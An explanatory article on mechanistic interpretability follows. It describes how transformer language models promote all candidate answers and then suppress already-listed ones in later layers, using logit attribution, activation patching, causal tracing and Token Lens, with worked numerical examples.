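# How language models promote candidate answers and then suppress repeats

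## How a prediction builds up inside a transformer

A language model is a program that reads text and scores every possible next piece. It picks one of the high-scoring pieces, appends it, and runs again on the longer text. When a user asks for three French cities, the model repeats this process until the list is complete. Paris may be a good first answer, but once it has been given, it should not be given again. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, found that two open models handled such lists by raising the scores of all the answers, including those already given, and then lowering the scores of the repeats in later layers. Researchers can look for this promote-then-suppress pattern because the transformer, the design behind most current language models, lets them read scores partway through the computation.

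### Tokens and logits

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, uses four tokens for "Colosseum", according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a browser tool that shows non-experts the inside of a model. An answer may therefore take several tokens, and the model starts by choosing only the first. A candidate is any token the model might output next, including the first token of a longer answer.

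The score of a token is its logit, a number that can take any value, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

p(token) = exp(logit of token) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

A token whose logit is one higher than another's is therefore about 2.7 times as likely, whatever the other tokens' logits are. Adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability, because the extra factor cancels in the division. Lowering the logit for Paris by 5 therefore has the same effect on the probabilities as raising every other token's logit by 5. Subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary can resolve this ambiguity, since a negative value then means "less than the average token". *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024), a study of how models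 recall single facts, uses these mean-centred logits.

### The residual stream

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may run from hundreds of entries in a small model to tens of thousands in a large one. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In the account that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out, no layer replaces the vector. Each one reads it, computes something, and adds the result back in. The running total at each position is the residual stream, and after the last layer it equals

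x = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a_L + m_L

where e is the vector of the token itself, a₁ to a_L are the outputs of the attention layers and m₁ to m_L are the outputs of the MLP layers (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron). Any part that writes to the stream counts as a component, whether it is a whole layer or a piece of one.

An attention layer moves information between positions using several attention heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, and the weights add up to 1. It then takes a weighted mix of what it reads at those positions, passes the mix through its own output matrix, and adds the result to the stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads is separable from what it copies, because one pair of matrices determines the weights and another pair determines the content.

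An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get a larger set of numbers, the neurons, applies a simple non-linear function to each, and multiplies the results by a second matrix to return to the width of the stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes attention as mainly routing information between positions, and MLPs as often transforming it and retrieving facts.

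When a model continues a numbered list, it predicts the next token from the residual stream at the last position, which might be the full stop after "2". An MLP at that position has no access to the word "Paris" a few tokens back, so it can help lower the score of "Paris" only if an attention head has already carried that information forward.

A component's output stays in the residual stream until another component cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in trained weights. Some neurons write nearly the opposite of what they read, and some heads attend mostly to the current token and appear to subtract what they find there. They suggest that this frees space for other information. Such erasure can also lower a candidate's logit, for reasons that may be unrelated to repetition.

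### Decoding the whole stream, or one component

At the end of the stack the model converts its final vector into logits:

logits = U · Norm(z)

U is the output matrix, with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and z is the vector to decode, usually the final state x. Norm is a normalisation step that controls the vector's size. The common version, RMSNorm, divides z by its root mean square (the square root of the average squared entry) and multiplies each entry by a learned constant. GPT-2 and other older models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean and adds a learned offset.

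The formula can also be applied to other vectors. If z is the whole residual stream at a middle layer, the result is the logit lens, an estimate of what the model would predict if it stopped there. Barez and colleagues credit the technique to nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer who introduced it in 2020. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the lens is applied at layer 20 to the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, and it ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. The lens has faults, especially in early layers. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave nothing readable before layer 21, according to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023).

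The logit lens shows the total so far but not what each component contributed. Direct logit attribution measures a single component's contribution by setting z to that component's output. The component promotes a candidate if the result is positive and suppresses it if the result is negative. Since a head's output is itself a weighted sum over earlier positions, Chughtai and colleagues could also split one head's contribution by the word it came from. In prompts about single facts, they found heads that raised many answers of the right type at once. For example, when the prompt contained "has the capital city", certain heads in the model Pythia-2.8b promoted many cities, largely regardless of which country the prompt named.

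Contributions add up to the model's real logits only if every component is divided by the same number, the root mean square of the final state. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a model has only the three components below and that the root mean square of its final state is 10. Each component's raw score is its output, with the learned constants applied, multiplied by the row of U for Paris, before any division.

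| Component | Raw score for Paris | Its own scale | Divided by its own scale | Divided by the final scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layer | 20 | 8 | 2.5 | 2 |
| MLP layer | 30 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Late attention head | −10 | 1 | −10 | −1 |
| Sum | 40 | | −2.5 | 4 |

The model's actual logit for Paris is 40/10, or 4. Dividing each component's output by the final scale and adding the results gives this value. Dividing each output by its own scale instead makes them all the same size, so the late head, which actually subtracts only one logit, appears to outweigh everything else, and the sum has the wrong sign. Yan and Jia therefore take the scale from the final layer's state when they decode a component. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) does the same algebraically, factoring out the scale so that the logits become a plain sum over layers.

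*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) checked the sum on real models. Each prompt showed a model a dozen sentences with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", then asked it to label one more. Gao and Gao measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. For single-token labels, this equals the difference between their logits. The contributions added up to the model's actual margin with a mean error of 0.045 in Qwen3-4B and 0.048 in SmolLM3-3B. Qwen's average margin was 0.68. Attention in the last six layers added 0.66 and attention in the nine layers before those added 0.14, while the late MLPs subtracted 0.11.

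A small net contribution can be the sum of large opposing ones. In one case from *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), attribution measured a net contribution of 0.7 logits from a model's final layer. A finer breakdown showed that features related to verifying and checking added 3.5 logits, while other features, including some for "assume" and related verbs, cancelled most of that. A layer that seems to do little for Paris may therefore be both promoting and suppressing it.

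Attribution correctly divides a logit among the components, but it only roughly predicts how far the logit would drop if one of them were removed. In the invented case, the attention layer contributes 2 logits to Paris. Without it, the other two components have a combined raw score of 20, but the stream is also smaller. If the stream's scale falls from 10 to 6, the logit falls from 4 to 20/6, or about 3.3, a loss of only 0.7. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this discrepancy for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They subtracted each head's output from the final stream, recomputed the normalisation, and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the attribution. The average disagreement was 49 percent of the average true effect. It was zero in a version of the model retrained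 to work without normalisation.

The changing scale also affects the logit lens, which normally divides by the scale of the layer it is decoding. For example, if Paris has a raw score of 60 and the stream has a scale of 10, the logit for Paris is 6. If the next layer writes a large vector that doesn't change Paris's raw score but raises the scale to 12, the lens will show a logit of 5, even though no component has suppressed Paris.

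### Ablation and activation patching

Decoding shows what a component writes. To find out whether the writing matters, researchers change it and watch the output.

Ablation removes a component's output. The crude form replaces the output with zeros, while mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a set of texts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside a model. Either way, the later layers run on the altered residual stream and may react to it. When an important head is ablated, backup heads sometimes take over part of its work, and they cite a study in which the backup heads restored about 70 percent of the lost effect. A weak effect from ablating a component is therefore poor evidence that the component does nothing.

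Activation patching replaces an internal state with the state from another run. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal states, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites one state with the saved version. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that state carried information about which landmark the prompt named. English grammar and the need for a place name can't explain the shift, because both prompts share them.

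The direction of the swap matters too. Putting a state from an altered prompt into a normal run tests whether the original state was necessary for the behaviour, while putting a normal state into an altered run tests whether that state is enough to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two tests can give different results. For example, if either of two heads can produce the behaviour alone, corrupting one of them changes nothing, but restoring either brings the behaviour back.

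### Paris, Marseille and Lyon

This example uses the prompt "List three cities from France: 1. Paris 2." and is limited to three candidate cities. The logits are invented, and the percentages are shares among those three.

| | Paris | Marseille | Lyon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits after the middle layers | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Share | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Logits if late layers take 5 from Paris | 1 | 5 | 4 |
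| Share | 1.3% | 72.1% | 26.5% |
| Logits if late layers instead add 3 to each rival | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Share | 9.0% | 66.5% | 24.5% |

If the model stopped after the middle layers, which promote the candidate answers, it would most likely output Paris again. The late layers suppress this repeat by subtracting 5 from the score for Paris. The other two scores don't change, so Marseille becomes the most likely answer.

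In the last two rows, Paris also drops from first place to third, and its probability falls from 66.5 to 9.0 percent, but this time its logit stays the same and the logits of its rivals rise. A chart of ranks or probabilities would show Paris falling in both cases, so we need the logits to distinguish them.

Another weakness of probabilities is that the same increase in a logit changes them by different amounts depending on where they start. Adding 1 to the logit for Paris after the middle layers raises its probability from 66.5 to 84.4 percent, but adding 1 after the suppression raises it only from 1.3 to 3.5 percent. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) recommends measuring differences between logits, and warns that probability can miss components that suppress the correct output.

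A fair claim of promote-then-suppress needs evidence for three things:

1. The model first raises the candidate.
2. It later lowers the candidate because the candidate has already appeared.
3. Removing the lowering makes the repeat more likely.

The initial rise matters because a model could avoid repeating itself without it. Yan and Jia describe an alternative mechanism in which some heads detect the answers already given and steer later heads away from promoting them. Under that mechanism, the model would never promote Paris at the second answer, so it would not need to suppress it.

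It is harder to show that the late layers lower Paris's logit because Paris has already been listed. The logit might instead fall because of erasure, or because a late layer lowers the logits of all capitals. If repetition is the cause, changing only the first answer, from "1. Paris 2." to "1. Toulouse 2.", should make the late layers stop lowering Paris's logit and start lowering Toulouse's. Patching states between the two runs can then locate the components responsible for the difference.

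Gao and Gao found an example of suppression in their labelling task. In Qwen3-4B, 24 heads, which they named brakes, write against whichever label the model saw most recently. Mean-ablating all 24 raised the margin by 1.39, compared with 0.22 for random heads from the same layers, and left the model biased towards the most recent label. In this task, unlike in a list, a label the model has already seen is often the right answer, so the brakes correct a bias towards recent labels rather than ban repeats. Removing any one brake in Qwen raised the margin by at most 0.13, though the group still stood out when Gao and Gao tested heads one at a time. In Llama-3.2-3B, the brakes did not stand out this way, and 271 of the 288 heads tested singly moved the margin by no more than 0.03. Yet removing all 24 heads ranked as brakes at once raised it by 1.90, compared with 0.12 for 24 random heads.

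## What each layer adds when a model lists three answers

The heads that Gao and Gao call brakes suppress labels that appear in the prompt. Listing cities is harder, because the new answers aren't in the prompt and the model has to recall them from training. Yan and Jia call this task one-to-many knowledge recall. The prompt names a subject, such as the United States, and a relation, such as "cities of", and the model has to give several correct answers without repeating any.

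### Two ways to avoid a repeat

Yan and Jia describe two mechanisms that could produce such a list. In the first, steering, the model retrieves one new answer at a time. Earlier research suggests that a model gathers facts about a subject at the subject's position, so the state at "France" could hold several cities, and different attention heads could extract different ones. Inhibition heads, which make later heads attend less to a repeated item, would detect Paris in the list and redirect the later heads to retrieve Marseille instead. Researchers had already found such heads in GPT-2 Small, in a task where one of two names occurs twice.

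In the second mechanism, the model retrieves all the cities at every answer step, including those already listed. Other heads then attend to the earlier answers and lower their logits, a behaviour called copy suppression. The retrieval and the suppression add up in the residual stream.

Both mechanisms can produce the same output. The invented numbers below are contributions to each logit at the second answer, after the model has listed Paris.

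| | Steering: Paris | Steering: Marseille | Promote then suppress: Paris | Promote then suppress: Marseille |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 1 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Late suppression | 0 | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 |

Marseille finishes 5 logits ahead under either mechanism. Researchers can tell the mechanisms apart only by looking inside the model to see whether the logit for Paris rises before it falls.

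### Cities, songs and films

Yan and Jia built three datasets from public collections, pairing countries with their cities, artists with their songs, and actors with their films, and left out any subject with fewer than three answers. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, two small open models with 32 layers each, and wrote three prompt templates for each model and dataset. For countries, the Llama prompts began "List three cities from", "Name three cities located in" and "Give the names of three cities in". Most of the Mistral prompts were worded differently, so a difference between the models' results could also come from the prompts.

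The models generated their lists by greedy decoding, which always takes the highest-scoring token, so each prompt produces only one list. Yan and Jia kept the lists in which all three answers matched the dataset. The table gives the number of correct lists for each template.

| Dataset | Subjects | Llama, templates 1 / 2 / 3 | Mistral, templates 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries and cities | 168 | 122 / 122 / 123 | 116 / 122 / 116 |
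| Artists and songs | 2,077 | 261 / 287 / 279 | 206 / 240 / 217 |
| Actors and films | 8,790 | 1,285 / 1,263 / 1,157 | 965 / 905 / 528 |

An earlier version of Yan and Jia's paper used only the first template, and the published version's limitations section still mentions a single template, apparently by oversight.

On average, Llama got 73 percent of the countries right but only 13 percent of the artists and 14 percent of the actors. For Mistral the figures were 70, 11 and 9 percent. Yan and Jia attribute the errors to obscure subjects, outdated datasets and strict marking, which counted "Mission: Impossible" as wrong if the dataset had only "Mission: Impossible - Fallout". Because the analysis uses only correct lists, it covers most countries but only a small minority of artists and actors, probably the better-known ones. Prompt wording also affected which lists were included, since Mistral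 produced little more than half as many correct lists with the third film template as with the first.

The main charts average over models, datasets and templates, with each dataset counting equally. Llama had about ten times as many correct film lists as city lists, so each of its city lists counts about ten times as much as a film list.

### From the subject to the answers

Yan and Jia studied each answer step by cutting the text off just before the answer. For Mistral's first Ed Sheeran song, the input ended at "1." and the next token was "Shape", from "Shape of You". They decoded the output of each attention and MLP layer at the last position, using the scale of the final state. From each output they read four logits, one for the first token of the subject and one for the first token of each of the three answers. The 64 outputs and three answer steps give 768 readings per list. Because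 they had already generated the whole list, they could see what a layer added to the third answer's logit at the first answer step.

Llama's list for China was Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. The findings are averages over all the lists, but these cities can stand for the first, second and third answers.

At answer step 1, the early layers add almost nothing to any of the four logits, although the lens can miss information there. In the middle layers, attention raises the logit of "China". China isn't a possible answer, so Yan and Jia interpret this as attention copying the subject to the last position, where the MLP layers can use it. From the middle layers onwards, the MLPs raise the logits of Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, even though the model has to output only Beijing at this step. Attention also raises the answers' logits at layer 25, but its contribution is close to zero and much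 smaller than the MLPs'.

At the second answer step, attention again raises China's logit, and the MLPs again raise the logits of all three cities, including Beijing. The MLP contributions are larger than at the first step. From about layer 28, attention lowers Beijing's logit, and the MLPs' contribution to it drops at the same depth.

At **answer step 3**, the MLP contributions grow again. Starting around layer 28, attention now subtracts from both Beijing and Shanghai, but not from Guangzhou.

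Attention starts to lower each city after the model has listed it. This helps to rule out the possibility that the late layers simply lower capitals or very common cities, because they would then lower Beijing at the first step too. Replacing Beijing with another city in an otherwise identical prompt would be a stronger test, since the text also gets longer between steps and the number before the answer changes.

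Because decoding is greedy, the model must have scored Beijing above Shanghai at the first step and Shanghai above Beijing at the second, so Beijing's logit fell relative to Shanghai's. Weaker promotion of Beijing, stronger promotion of Shanghai, or direct subtraction from Beijing could have caused this. In the readings, the MLPs still promote Beijing at the second step, and late attention subtracts from it. Promote-then-suppress predicts both findings, while pure steering predicts neither. A mixture of the two is still possible, because heads that retrieve Beijing less strongly than before would not produce a negative reading.

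The evidence that MLPs suppress earlier answers is less clear. Yan and Jia describe the MLP logits for all three answers as consistently positive from the middle layers on, but they also report that MLPs "decrease the logit of previous answers" at about layer 28. Both can be true if the MLPs still raise Beijing's logit but by less than before, which would be weaker promotion rather than suppression. MLPs can't read earlier positions, so Yan and Jia suspected that the MLPs were responding to attention's output. They tested this separately by blocking attention to the earlier answers.

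After suppression, both attention and MLPs raise the answers' logits again in the last few layers, especially those of the new answers. Yan and Jia suggest that these layers adjust the model's confidence. For example, if a layer added 3 to the logits of all three cities, their order would stay the same, but each would become about 20 times as likely relative to any token outside the three.

The datasets differ mainly in the middle attention layers. For countries, these layers visibly raise the cities as well as the country. For songs and films, they raise the answers much less, so more of the promotion comes from the MLPs. The small rise at layer 25 in the averaged chart therefore probably comes mostly from the countries. Heads that promote many cities at once, like those Chughtai and colleagues found, could explain it.

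A positive reading doesn't show where the model stores the knowledge. An MLP at layer 26 might retrieve Shanghai from its own weights, or it might amplify a weak signal for Shanghai that an earlier layer wrote. Yan and Jia acknowledge that they couldn't tell which of these happens.

### Does the model promote every correct answer?

Yan and Jia conclude that the models promote all possible answers, but they tracked only three per list. China has hundreds of cities, and the MLPs might promote untracked ones such as Chengdu and Wuhan as much as Guangzhou, or hardly at all. The tracked answers are a poor guide to the rest because the models went on to output each of them.

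The study also did not measure wrong answers. If the MLPs raised Tokyo as much as Guangzhou, they would be promoting large Asian cities in general, and some other component would have to pick out the Chinese ones. A fuller test would track correct cities that the model never lists, along with cities in other countries.

Relying on the sign of a reading has another problem. A reading of +2 for Beijing doesn't make it more likely if the same layer also adds 2 to every other token, and Yan and Jia don't describe subtracting the average over the vocabulary. Comparing two candidates at the same layer avoids this problem. If attention adds −1 to Beijing and +1 to Guangzhou, Beijing loses 2 logits relative to Guangzhou, whatever the average is. So the finding that late attention separates earlier answers from new ones is more secure than the finding that the MLPs promote all three.

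The readings also cover only the first token of each answer, so they can't distinguish two answers that start the same way. Llama's films for Meryl Streep were "The Devil Wears Prada", "The Iron Lady" and "Sophie's Choice". At the second answer step, the readings for the first two films are identical because both titles start with "The". Yan and Jia don't report removing such lists. The overlap probably weakens the pattern in the averages, since it makes earlier and new answers look alike. The model also sometimes avoids a repeat at a later token. After "2. The", it still has to rank "Iron" above "Devil", and Yan and Jia didn't decode that choice.

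Averages can also hide differences between lists. A mean attention reading of −1 for the first answer could come from −1 in every list, or from −4 in a quarter of the lists and zero in the rest. Yan and Jia chart each model and dataset separately, which makes it less likely that a single group produced the whole pattern, but they don't count how many lists show both the rise and the fall.

Yan and Jia kept only lists with three different correct answers, so the readings show what happens when a model avoids repetition, with no failures for comparison. Suppose a model listed Paris twice. If its late attention layers had subtracted just as much from Paris as they do in a correct list, the size of that subtraction couldn't explain why other lists avoid the repeat. If they had subtracted much less, the case for suppression would be stronger. Yan and Jia leave incorrect lists to future work.

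Yan and Jia examined whether some attention heads promote answers while others suppress them. For each token, they counted a head as promoting it if the head's logit was more than one standard deviation above the average for all heads in the same layer, and as suppressing it if the logit was more than one standard deviation below. They then counted how often each head promoted at least one of the four tokens and how often it suppressed at least one. Heads that promoted more often also tended to suppress more often, so they suggested that recall and suppression may not be independent.

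However, this way of counting makes such a correlation likely, because heads with large outputs will often pass both thresholds and heads that stay close to the layer's average will rarely pass either. A head that specialised in avoiding repeats, by raising Guangzhou and lowering Beijing, would also count as doing both.

### Longer lists and later studies

Yan and Jia also asked for five answers, using one template. Only the film dataset gave more than 100 correct lists from each model. Llama gave correct lists for 582 of the 7,914 actors and Mistral for 422. At the fourth and fifth answers, attention still suppressed the earlier answers and the MLPs still promoted new ones. With ten answers, the models gave too few correct lists to analyse. Llama got 56 of 154 countries right and Mistral got 45.

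Both models date from 2023 or 2024, and nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the layer readings on newer models. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions with three to ten answers each, could supply longer lists for such a replication. It scores a model's knowledge separately from its formatting, but it measures only the model's output.

The closest later work is *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), which studies repeated names in the older GPT-2 and Pythia models. One of its additional tasks gives the capital of one place, then the capital of another, and then returns to the first. The correct final answer is a repeat, so a model that strongly suppressed every earlier answer would get it wrong. Yan and Jia's lists never require a repeat, so they can't show whether late attention suppresses any answer that has already appeared or does so only when the task requires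 a new one.

Research on questions with a single answer gives some support for the timing. Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, put 2,256 factual questions to four open models, including Llama-3.1-8B. Rana averaged the internal states of questions that received the same answer, then checked at each layer whether a question's state was closest to the average for its own answer. The share that passed jumped at a single layer, 47 to 71 percent of the way through the network depending on the model. In a 32-layer model, that would be between about layers 15 and 23, well before the suppression that Yan and Jia saw. The comparison is useful because Rana's test measures distances between internal states and doesn't need the output matrix.

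Rana also looked at near misses, which are questions a model answered wrongly but got right in multiple-choice form. At the layer of the jump, the average for the right answer was already among the closest to the model's state. A model may therefore have several candidates available at that layer even when a question has only one answer.

At the output, by contrast, one candidate usually dominates. *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues, 2025) examined the output probabilities each time a model generated a label, in tasks where several labels can apply to the same text. Models tended to suppress all but one label at each step, and fine-tuning strengthened this tendency. "Suppress" here means that a label has a low probability, which can happen even if no component lowers its logit. Looking only at the output can therefore miss the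 kind of promotion that Yan and Jia found, in which the model also promotes Shanghai and Guangzhou at the step where it outputs Beijing.

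## Which earlier words drive promotion and suppression

The layer readings show when a model promotes and suppresses answers, but not which earlier words it uses. When the model is about to give its second answer about China, the input is "List three cities from China: 1. Beijing 2." The model might use "China" only to recall cities and "Beijing" only to avoid a repeat, or it might use both words for both purposes. To investigate this, Yan and Jia used the second half of their study to find the positions that affect the answer, then measure what attention and the MLPs do with the information there.

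### Causal tracing

Causal tracing, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a kind of activation patching that damages a word and then repairs part of the computation. It needs three runs:

1. The model reads the normal prompt, and the researcher saves its internal states.
2. The researcher adds random noise to the initial vectors of a word such as "China", which makes the original answer less likely.
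3. The researcher repeats the noisy run, but restores a component's output at one position to its saved value.

The effect of the restored state is

effect = p(answer, with noise and the state restored) − p(answer, with noise)

where the answer is the one the model gave to the normal prompt. As an invented example, suppose that Shanghai has a probability of 0.80 normally and 0.10 with noise. If restoring one state brings it back to 0.65, the effect is 0.55, and that state can replace most of what the noise destroyed.

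The researcher has to choose how much noise to add. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) used three times the standard deviation of the subjects' initial vectors.

Yan and Jia traced 100 lists from each dataset, adding noise to the subject and to the earlier answers separately. The effect peaked at about 0.55 in both cases. The peaks came at these places:

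| Word with noise | Where attention matters most | Where MLPs matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Last position, middle layers | Subject, early layers; last position, late layers |
| Earlier answers | Last position, middle and final layers | Earlier answers, early layers; last position, late layers |

This suggests that early MLPs process a word at its own position, attention carries the result to the last position, and late MLPs use it there. For earlier answers, attention has a second peak in the final layers, where the layer readings also show it subtracting from those answers.

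An effect can't exceed the amount of probability that the noise removed, so the similar peaks don't mean that "China" and "Beijing" matter equally. They also don't show whether each word helps promote Shanghai or suppress Beijing, because the effect tracks the probability of Shanghai, which either would raise. A noisy vector matches no real word, so the noise may disturb information about the kind of list as well as the identity of the city. Replacing Beijing with another Chinese city would avoid this problem.

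Restoring a hidden state can also have a large effect even if the model doesn't need that state. Choe and colleagues checked for this by restoring the hidden state but keeping one attention or MLP layer at its noisy value, which should reduce the recovery if the layer matters. In GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, both restoring states and keeping layers noisy pointed to early MLPs at the subject. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on it, restoring states pointed to early attention instead, but keeping that attention noisy hardly reduced the recovery. Choe and colleagues then removed the layers' outputs, five layers at a time, and concluded that early attention does matter in the Qwen-based models. The route through early MLPs may therefore be specific to some model families, including the Llama family that Yan and Jia studied.

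### Token Lens

Yan and Jia introduced Token Lens to find out what attention does with each word. It splits an attention layer's output into parts by the position each part came from, then decodes them separately.

At the last position, an attention head gives each token j a weight p_j. It also computes a value vector v_j from the state at that token. For a chosen set of tokens, such as all the tokens of "Meryl Streep", the head's output is

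h = Σ p_j · v_j

with the sum taken over the chosen tokens only. The next step joins the results from all n heads end to end and multiplies them by the layer's output projection, W_O:

a = W_O · [h₁, h₂, …, h_n]

The vector a is the part of the layer's output that comes from the chosen tokens. Decoding it with the final normalisation and output matrix gives its contribution to each logit.

The following invented example has one head, vectors of two numbers and no learned constants. The output projection doubles the first number and multiplies the second by −3. The final scale is 2, and the rows of the output matrix are (1, 2) for Beijing and (1, 0) for Shanghai.

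| | Attention to "China" | Attention to "Beijing" |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Value vector | (10, 0) | (2, 4) |
| Weight times value | (2, 0) | (1, 2) |
| After the output projection | (4, 0) | (2, −6) |
| Divided by the final scale | (2, 0) | (1, −3) |
| Contribution to Beijing's logit | 2 | −5 |
| Contribution to Shanghai's logit | 2 | 1 |

For Beijing, the last step is 1 × 1 + (−3) × 2 = −5. Reading "China" promotes both cities equally, while reading "Beijing" suppresses Beijing and slightly promotes Shanghai. Together, the two words add −3 to Beijing and 3 to Shanghai. The layer readings would show only these totals, plus whatever the other words add, so they would not show that the same head also promotes Beijing when it reads "China".

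If every part uses the same final scale, the tokens' contributions add up exactly to the layer's reading. But Token Lens assigns these contributions to positions rather than words. By a late layer, the state at "Beijing" may include information that earlier heads copied from "China", and Token Lens attributes all of it to "Beijing".

Token Lens also takes the attention weights as given. If "Beijing" makes a head attend less to "China", Token Lens attributes any lost promotion to "China", even though "Beijing" caused the change. Inhibition heads would act through this kind of change, so Token Lens can't rule out that steering contributes to the result.

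### Attention knockout

MLPs can't read other positions, so Token Lens has nothing to split in their output. Yan and Jia therefore ran the model twice, once normally and once with the last position unable to attend to the chosen word. They set the attention weights for that word to zero in every head of every layer, then compared what each MLP contributed in the two runs:

change = MLP's logit in the normal run − MLP's logit in the blocked run

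If an MLP adds 4 to Shanghai normally but only 1 when the model can't attend to "China", the change is +3, so the MLP uses information from "China" to promote Shanghai. If it adds 2 to Beijing normally but 5 when the model can't attend to "Beijing", the change is −3. Yan and Jia interpret a negative change as suppression, but here the MLP still raises Beijing by 2 in the normal run, so attending to "Beijing" weakens the promotion without reversing it.

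Yan and Jia adapted the method from Geva, Bastings and colleagues' *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). Geva and colleagues set the blocked word's raw score to minus infinity before softmax turns the scores into attention weights, so its weight becomes zero and the other weights increase to make up the difference. Yan and Jia's formula sets the weight itself to zero, which leaves the others unchanged.

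In the example above, "China" has a weight of 0.2, "Beijing" 0.5 and the remaining words 0.3. Blocking "Beijing" before softmax doubles the weight on "China" to 0.4, so the head promotes both cities more strongly. Blocking it after softmax leaves "China" at 0.2 but makes the weights add up to 0.5, which never happens in normal use.

With either version, information from the blocked word can still reach the last position indirectly. The last position can't read "Beijing", but it can read the "2" after it, and the state at "2" may already contain information about Beijing. Geva and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. To reduce it, they blocked several neighbouring layers at once, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Yan and Jia blocked all the layers, which stops the last position from ever reading the word directly but doesn't stop other positions from passing the information on.

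### What the model takes from the subject

Token Lens confirmed that the middle attention layers raise the logit of "China" by attending to "China". They also raise the cities' logits, but by less. The small rise at layer 25 in the layer readings comes from this attention to the subject.

When Yan and Jia blocked attention to the subject, the MLPs from the middle layers to the late ones contributed less to all the answers at every answer step. This supports their account, in which attention brings subject information to the last position and the MLPs use it to promote answers. It is stronger evidence than the layer readings alone, which showed only that one rise came after the other.

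The model later suppresses the subject too. From about layer 28, attention to "China" lowers the logit of "China". In late layers, the changes in MLP output are also negative for "China", especially at the second and third steps. Yan and Jia suggest that this keeps the model from listing the country as one of its own cities. The late layers therefore suppress both the answers already listed and the subject, a prompt word that earlier layers promoted but that was never an answer. Copy suppression could account for both cases.

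### How models retrieve a single fact

Earlier work on single facts describes in more detail what happens at the subject. Geva and colleagues studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which GPT-2 and GPT-J complete with "Apple". For each model, they used about 1,200 queries that it answered correctly, and they found three stages.

First, early MLPs add information about the subject at its last token. Geva and colleagues decoded the hidden state at that token and measured what share of the 50 highest-scoring tokens, ignoring common words, also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose to nearly 50 percent in the later layers. Removing ten consecutive early MLP layers in GPT-2 reduced it by about 88 percent, while removing attention layers reduced it by less than 30 percent.

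Next, information about the relation ("is owned by") reaches the last position. Blocking attention to the words outside the subject lowered the answer's probability by 35 to 45 percent. Then, in the middle and upper layers, the last position attends to the subject and extracts the answer. Blocking that attention lowered the answer's probability by up to 60 percent.

In GPT-2, attention layers extracted the answer more often than MLP layers did. For 68.2 percent of queries, at least one attention layer's output had the final answer as its highest-scoring token, compared with 31.3 percent for MLP layers. This seems to conflict with Yan and Jia's finding that attention mainly copies the subject's name and the MLPs promote the answers.

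Part of the difference may come from the measurements. Geva and colleagues counted only layers that ranked the answer first, while Yan and Jia averaged the size of the answer's logit. The models and tasks also differ, and nobody seems to have applied both measures to the same lists.

Another possibility is that attention carries more information about the answers than the decoding reveals. When an attention layer in GPT-2 extracted an answer, that answer ranked on average only about 1,000th in the decoded state at the subject, so the state held the information in a form that the output matrix did not score highly. Similarly, attention might bring information about Chinese cities to the last position while Token Lens shows mostly "China". The late MLPs would then be converting this information into logits, not recalling the cities from their own weights. This is plausible because "three cities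 from" comes before "China" in the prompts, so the state at "China" can already reflect that the question is about cities.

The most recent evidence comes from Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. They studied Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of one of Yan and Jia's models, on 2,000 single-fact prompts each. They copied the subject's state after a given layer into all the later layers at the same position, so those layers could add nothing to it. If the model still answered correctly, the subject needed no further processing. On average, this point came after about layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen, though in some cases it came as late as layer 15 or 20.

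They then looked for a minimal set of layers that was enough to produce the correct answer. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they passed Merkel's state through only some of the early layers and gave the skipped layers states from a run about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German" instead of "English", the answer didn't depend on the skipped layers. Most facts needed several layers, but a third of the minimal sets in Llama and over three quarters in Qwen skipped at least one.

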